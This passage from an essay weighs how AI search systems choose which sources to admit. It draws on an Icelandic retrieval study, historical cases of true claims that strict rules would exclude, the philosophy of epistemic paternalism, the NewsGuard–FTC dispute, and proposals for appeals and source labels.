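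When the archive had nothing on a question, the model usually reported this. That counts as a failure in the scoring, but it is how a system with an admissibility standard should behave when no source passes. When the archive did cover the question, the archive version's answers were about as accurate as the web version's and more often fit to publish. However, the restriction reduced coverage. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed in both versions, the web version answered 82 that the archive version did not, while the archive version answered only 8 that the web version did not.

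The list of trusted domains had little effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the questions with and without the list in the prompt. Listed domains received 21 percent of 1,183 citations with the list and 12 percent of 1,330 without it.

If software had enforced the list, it would have excluded RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The list, which the researchers took from an independent fact-checking project, does include Ireland's public broadcaster. It also includes the Irish branch of the European Movement, which favors European integration, although the same prompt warns against advocacy groups.

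A system's choice of sources can also be unstable. The web version never cited RÚV in the main test, yet RÚV received 50 citations in each half of the list experiment. The runs used the same model and nearly the same prompt. They were a few days apart and collected the citations in different formats, and the researchers could identify no other difference. Nobody had decided to leave RÚV out, so there was no decision to challenge.

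The flags are individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure how well they agreed. The flags also show the limits of rating whole websites. On the news site Vísir, reviewers flagged only opinion pieces by members of the public as untrustworthy, not the newsroom's reporting. One reviewer flagged a source when it was used as evidence of fact but later accepted it in an answer about the public debate, in effect admitting it for a limited purpose.

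### True claims that a strict check rejects

On December 30, 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat that patients in Wuhan had SARS. The virus was actually a new relative of the one that causes SARS, but he was right about the danger. Police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. Two weeks after his warning, the World Health Organization was still repeating the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence that the virus spread between people.

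A rule requiring two independent origins would have excluded a screenshot of Li's message, and a system that preferred official sources would have chosen the worse account. Admitting every such screenshot would not solve this, because most alarming messages from people who say they are doctors are probably not early signs of a pandemic. A system could instead have reported that one doctor had warned of a SARS-like illness, that nobody had confirmed it, and that the authorities disagreed.

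Whistleblowers often have to hide the facts that a provenance test checks. In October 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, partly citing unnamed former employees, that the blood-testing company Theranos ran few of its tests on its own machines. Theranos denied this under its own name. A test of who made each statement would have admitted the denial and excluded the employees' claims. However, the reporter knew who the employees were, and a newspaper with something to lose had vouched for them. A gatekeeper could treat that as partial authentication, which an anonymous forum post would lack.

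Evidence sometimes shows that an official source is wrong. In September 2015 the pediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha announced that more children in Flint, Michigan, had high levels of lead in their blood after the city changed its water supply. State officials disputed her findings, then accepted them within about two weeks. Language models already favor official sources, and a rule that ranked government pages above individuals would have reinforced that preference. Her findings had not yet been peer reviewed, but she had compared blood tests from before and after the change, so a standard based on method could have admitted them.

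Exclusion can also lose findings that contradict a consensus. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium in the early 1980s, most specialists blamed stress and acid. A system that deferred to specialists, as in Cheng's consensus rule, would have given the wrong answer for years. But Marshall and Warren published their work in *The Lancet* in 1984, and a system that evaluated methods could have reported it as a minority finding.

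Local outlets and outlets in small languages have few others around to confirm their stories, and better reporting can't solve that. Suppose each outlet independently covers 40 percent of the true stories in its area. If the area has ten outlets, 95 percent of the stories appear in at least two of them, compared with 16 percent if it has only two outlets. A rule requiring two origins would therefore exclude most true local news in the two-outlet area, even if both outlets were excellent.

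Lowering the requirement for small languages also carries a risk, because planted pages do best where reliable ones are scarce or missing. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and the researchers point out that this is the case in Icelandic for many of their questions. A local paper's record over several years offers some protection, because a vendor can't produce one quickly. The system could accept such a paper as a single source for ordinary news, name it in the answer, and keep the stricter rule for claims that could do serious harm.

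### Withholding evidence for someone's own good

A filter determines what other people will not read. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked when that is justified. Courts exclude relevant evidence to keep jurors from being misled, which breaks the obvious rule that anyone who controls evidence should share whatever is relevant and easy to share. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes Goldman's comparison of the rules of evidence, which protect jurors from their own "folly", to parents who keep dangerous toys from children.

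Goldman called the practice epistemic paternalism. As Joly Chock and Matheson (2020) summarize it in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, it occurs when someone who controls communication replaces the audience's judgment with their own in order to improve what the audience believes. Goldman considered withholding evidence justified if it leads people to more true beliefs and fewer false ones, provided there are grounds to regard the controller as an expert. He also accepted limits, which Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, list as the controller's status and power, the scope of the control, and the rights of citizens.

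Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later made the definition more exact. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, sets out its three conditions:

- The act interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit.
- The person who interferes does not consult them about it.
- The purpose is to make them better off in what they know or believe.

Ahlstrom-Vij considers such an act justified if it meets two further conditions. The evidence must make it highly likely that "everyone does or will benefit", compared with the alternatives. Other kinds of reasons, such as moral ones, must favor the interference or at least not count against it. He admits the last condition is too strict, since a weak moral reason shouldn't always defeat a strong case for withholding.

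Under this definition, a filter in AI search is paternalistic if it is hidden, but not if users know it is on and can turn it off, because they have then in effect been consulted. The definition also says "everyone", and a filter that improves answers in English but worsens them in Icelandic doesn't benefit everyone, even if it improves answers on average.

Thomas Scanlon doubted that such protection respects people's autonomy. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that it can help people form beliefs in an informed way, and Pritchard argues that a small loss of autonomy now may bring more of it later. These replies are more convincing when the person protected is a child than when it is an adult who asked a search engine a question and would have liked to see what it found.

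Pritchard also argues that true belief is not the only thing worth promoting. Suppose a filter removes every page that sells magnesium. The user correctly learns that magnesium does little for cramps, but not why so many people think otherwise, and may be fooled by the next supplement. Someone who sees the sales page with an explanation of its weaknesses might judge the next sales page better.

Croce rejects Goldman's demand for expertise, arguing that knowing a subject is a different ability from knowing when to interfere with someone else's inquiry. A pharmacologist may know what magnesium does but not what a particular reader already believes. This is a serious problem for a filter that serves millions of strangers. A page that misleads on one question may contain a fact the reader needs for another. For instance, the forum post is poor evidence that magnesium works, but it might name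 a batch of tablets that made the writer ill, and a reader with the same tablets would want to know.

The remaining objection is about the power that excluding sources gives an AI company. *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial form of power, because it influences what others believe and what they can justify. A judge who excludes evidence has this power over one trial, in front of two parties who can object, while an AI company has it over every question its users ask. Neither of Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions for justified interference depends on whether the controller profits from it.

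### Who could set the standard

Someone has to decide which sources pass, and every candidate has a conflict of interest or a practical weakness.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Can test the effect of a rule on its own system | May have business deals with publishers, and may be the subject of the reporting |
| The user | Consents to the filter | Has little time, and may choose only agreeable sources |
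| A public body | Answers to voters or a legislature | Would judge reporting about the government |
| A volunteer community | Can argue in public and revise its decisions | May not represent readers, and works slowly |
| A ratings firm | Specializes in the task | Depends on its customers, and is open to political pressure |

User choice is the simplest way to avoid paternalism. The Icelandic researchers suggest letting people restrict the sources for an answer to certain domains or types, but note that few mainstream systems offer this. Most people would keep the default settings, so someone would still have to choose the defaults. The researchers are also wary of an approved list run by a public body, since it would concentrate editorial power in whoever maintained it.

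Wikipedia has the best-known community standard. Its English edition keeps a list of "perennial sources" that editors have repeatedly argued about. Editors rate these sources from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", the rating they gave the *Daily Mail* in 2017. Any editor can join a discussion, an editor who took no part usually sums up the outcome, and the list links to the arguments. Ratings can vary by topic, and editors may sometimes cite even a deprecated source for what it says about itself.

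The list's approach to unlisted sources is also sensible. A source is usually absent only because editors haven't argued about it often enough, and they judge such sources case by case. The news-checking system that gave every unlisted domain a trust score of zero instead treated absence as a sign of unreliability.

Developers of retrieval systems should still be careful about copying Wikipedia's list. Volunteers made it for an encyclopedia, which can wait for better sources, and editors of other language editions make their own decisions. Wikipedia's editors also don't consider Wikipedia a reliable source for its own articles. The Icelandic reviewers agreed, and one complained that "everyone and their grandmother" can write on it.

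### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard, a New York company, rates the reliability of news sources and sells its ratings to readers, advertisers and others. It says it covers more than 35,000 publishers. Its dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, shows what can happen when a private rating affects other people's income.

In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records since 2018, including its methods, customers and communications. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written six months earlier that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the company produced more than 41,000 pages before asking the agency in January 2026 to withdraw the order. NewsGuard sued in February.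 Its lawyers at FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, argue that rating news sites is journalism, which the First Amendment protects.

The FTC says it was investigating advertisers, who may have broken antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to use such ratings to withhold advertising. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, points out that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 outstanding in the investigation, that the agency had narrowed it, and that the company had not shown any change in what it published. NewsGuard replied that the agency was punishing it on the false premise that its ratings disfavor conservatives. Its legal costs had exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

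The agency dropped the demand in April 2026, after settling with three large advertising companies. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew similar demands to two other groups the same week. NewsGuard considers the settlement worse than the demand because it limits how potential customers may use ratings. A judge refused to temporarily block the FTC's actions, saying that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes appeal judges questioning NewsGuard's lawyer on the same point.

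The court can decide this case without determining whether the ratings are accurate, because the legal questions are whether advertisers colluded and whether the government retaliated. A cartel could use fair ratings, and even biased ratings could be protected speech. An AI company that adopted one firm's ratings as its admissibility rule would therefore depend on the outcome of a lawsuit that can't establish whether the rule works.

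The settlement bars the advertising companies from directing clients' money according to views about a news source's truthfulness or journalistic standards, unless the client explicitly asks. That term is worth copying, whatever the FTC's motives. A search company could likewise let users turn on outside ratings from several firms with different methods. It would still need a default, which should rest on tests the company can explain page by page.

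### What fair procedure would require

A website may never learn that it has dropped out of AI answers, whereas a publisher affected by a court's evidence rules can at least read them. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) describes the same problem on social media, where platforms quietly reduce the reach of a post. It finds that neither China's rules on recommendation algorithms nor the EU's AI Act ensures enough transparency or redress. Exclusion can hurt a publisher, but Friedmann argues that inclusion does too, because people who read the AI answer no longer visit the site.

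A fair system would publish its rules, including how it treats unknowns and which kinds of page are exempt. Publishing the rules helps people who want to cheat, but the designer can disclose what a page must show and keep some of the methods for detecting fakes private. The system would also record a reason for each exclusion, specific enough for the publisher to act on. For example, a mechanic whose guide to brake noise was excluded could quickly fix "no date, and we could not identify the author," but would not know what to change if the reason were "low trust score."

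The publisher then needs a way to appeal to someone other than the gatekeeper that made the ruling. If the system stores its rulings with the page, one successful appeal corrects every later answer. Companies that mass-produce promotional articles could file thousands of appeals, so an appeal should have to include new evidence, such as a registration number or the missing original. Readers and researchers should be able to appeal too, since the author of a leaked report may be afraid to.

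Error rates matter most, because a rule can look neutral and still work badly for some people. The relevant figure is the share of sound pages that the system wrongly excludes. These numbers are invented:

| Language | Sound pages tested | Wrongly excluded | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Icelandic | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 1,100 | 80 | 7% |

If a company published only the bottom row, its filter would seem good. The Icelandic sample is small, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but that is precise enough to show the problem.

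Viewpoint is harder to assess, because a filter can treat two viewpoints equally and still remove more pages from one. Suppose two political camps publish 200 pages each, and 150 of the first camp's pages are sound but only 50 of the second's. A filter that wrongly excludes 10 percent of each camp's sound pages and correctly excludes 80 percent of its unsound ones will remove 55 pages from the first camp and 125 from the second. The second camp will call this bias. The filter would be biased in the sense that matters here if it excluded a larger share of that camp's sound pages.

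Measuring this requires someone to decide which pages are sound, and that person may have political views too. In the Icelandic study, the outlet with the most flags was one of only two in the sample whose audiences lean nationalist. Its reporting may have been weak, or the reviewers, who the researchers acknowledge might seem pro-EU, may have judged it more harshly. A better test would have several reviewers who disagree about the EU judge every page, with the outlet's name hidden where possible. The system should also check whole answers for balance, because an answer can be one-sided even if every source in it deserves to pass.

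### Labels instead of exclusion

Bentham preferred warnings to exclusion, and a label is a warning attached to a source. A label leaves the decision to the reader, and a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken exclusion. The Icelandic researchers suggest that independent experts could label sources, so that the institution giving the answers doesn't also judge the sources. The researchers have not tested how users would respond to the labels.

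Tests of labels elsewhere are discouraging. In a randomized trial published in 2022, Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested a NewsGuard browser extension that shows ratings beside links. On average, the extension did not improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their false beliefs, though it may have improved the habits of the heaviest readers of unreliable sites. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made unmarked false headlines seem more credible. Labeling on the web is always incomplete, so it can do the same harm.

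Labels may work better in AI answers, where a single sentence can state a source's weakness next to the claim. But the model and the user need different treatment, because keeping a page from a language model doesn't wrong it. The system could exclude pages from the model's prompt and still list them for the user, with a note such as "left out: three pages from companies that sell magnesium". This would avoid most of Goldman's problem, since the system would withhold nothing from the user. The user could open the pages, the publisher could find out about the exclusion, and a researcher could count the pages excluded by mistake.

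Few users will read the list, though, so a wrongly excluded page would still have almost no influence. I would therefore label claims in the answer itself when they are important, plausible and unconfirmed, as Li's warning was. A label such as "One doctor reports this, and the authorities deny it" gives readers something to act on without presenting the claim as true.

Some material should stay out of the list as well. A link to a page that installs malware is dangerous however it is labeled, and an anonymous accusation against a private person harms them as soon as someone reads it, even if it is marked as unconfirmed.
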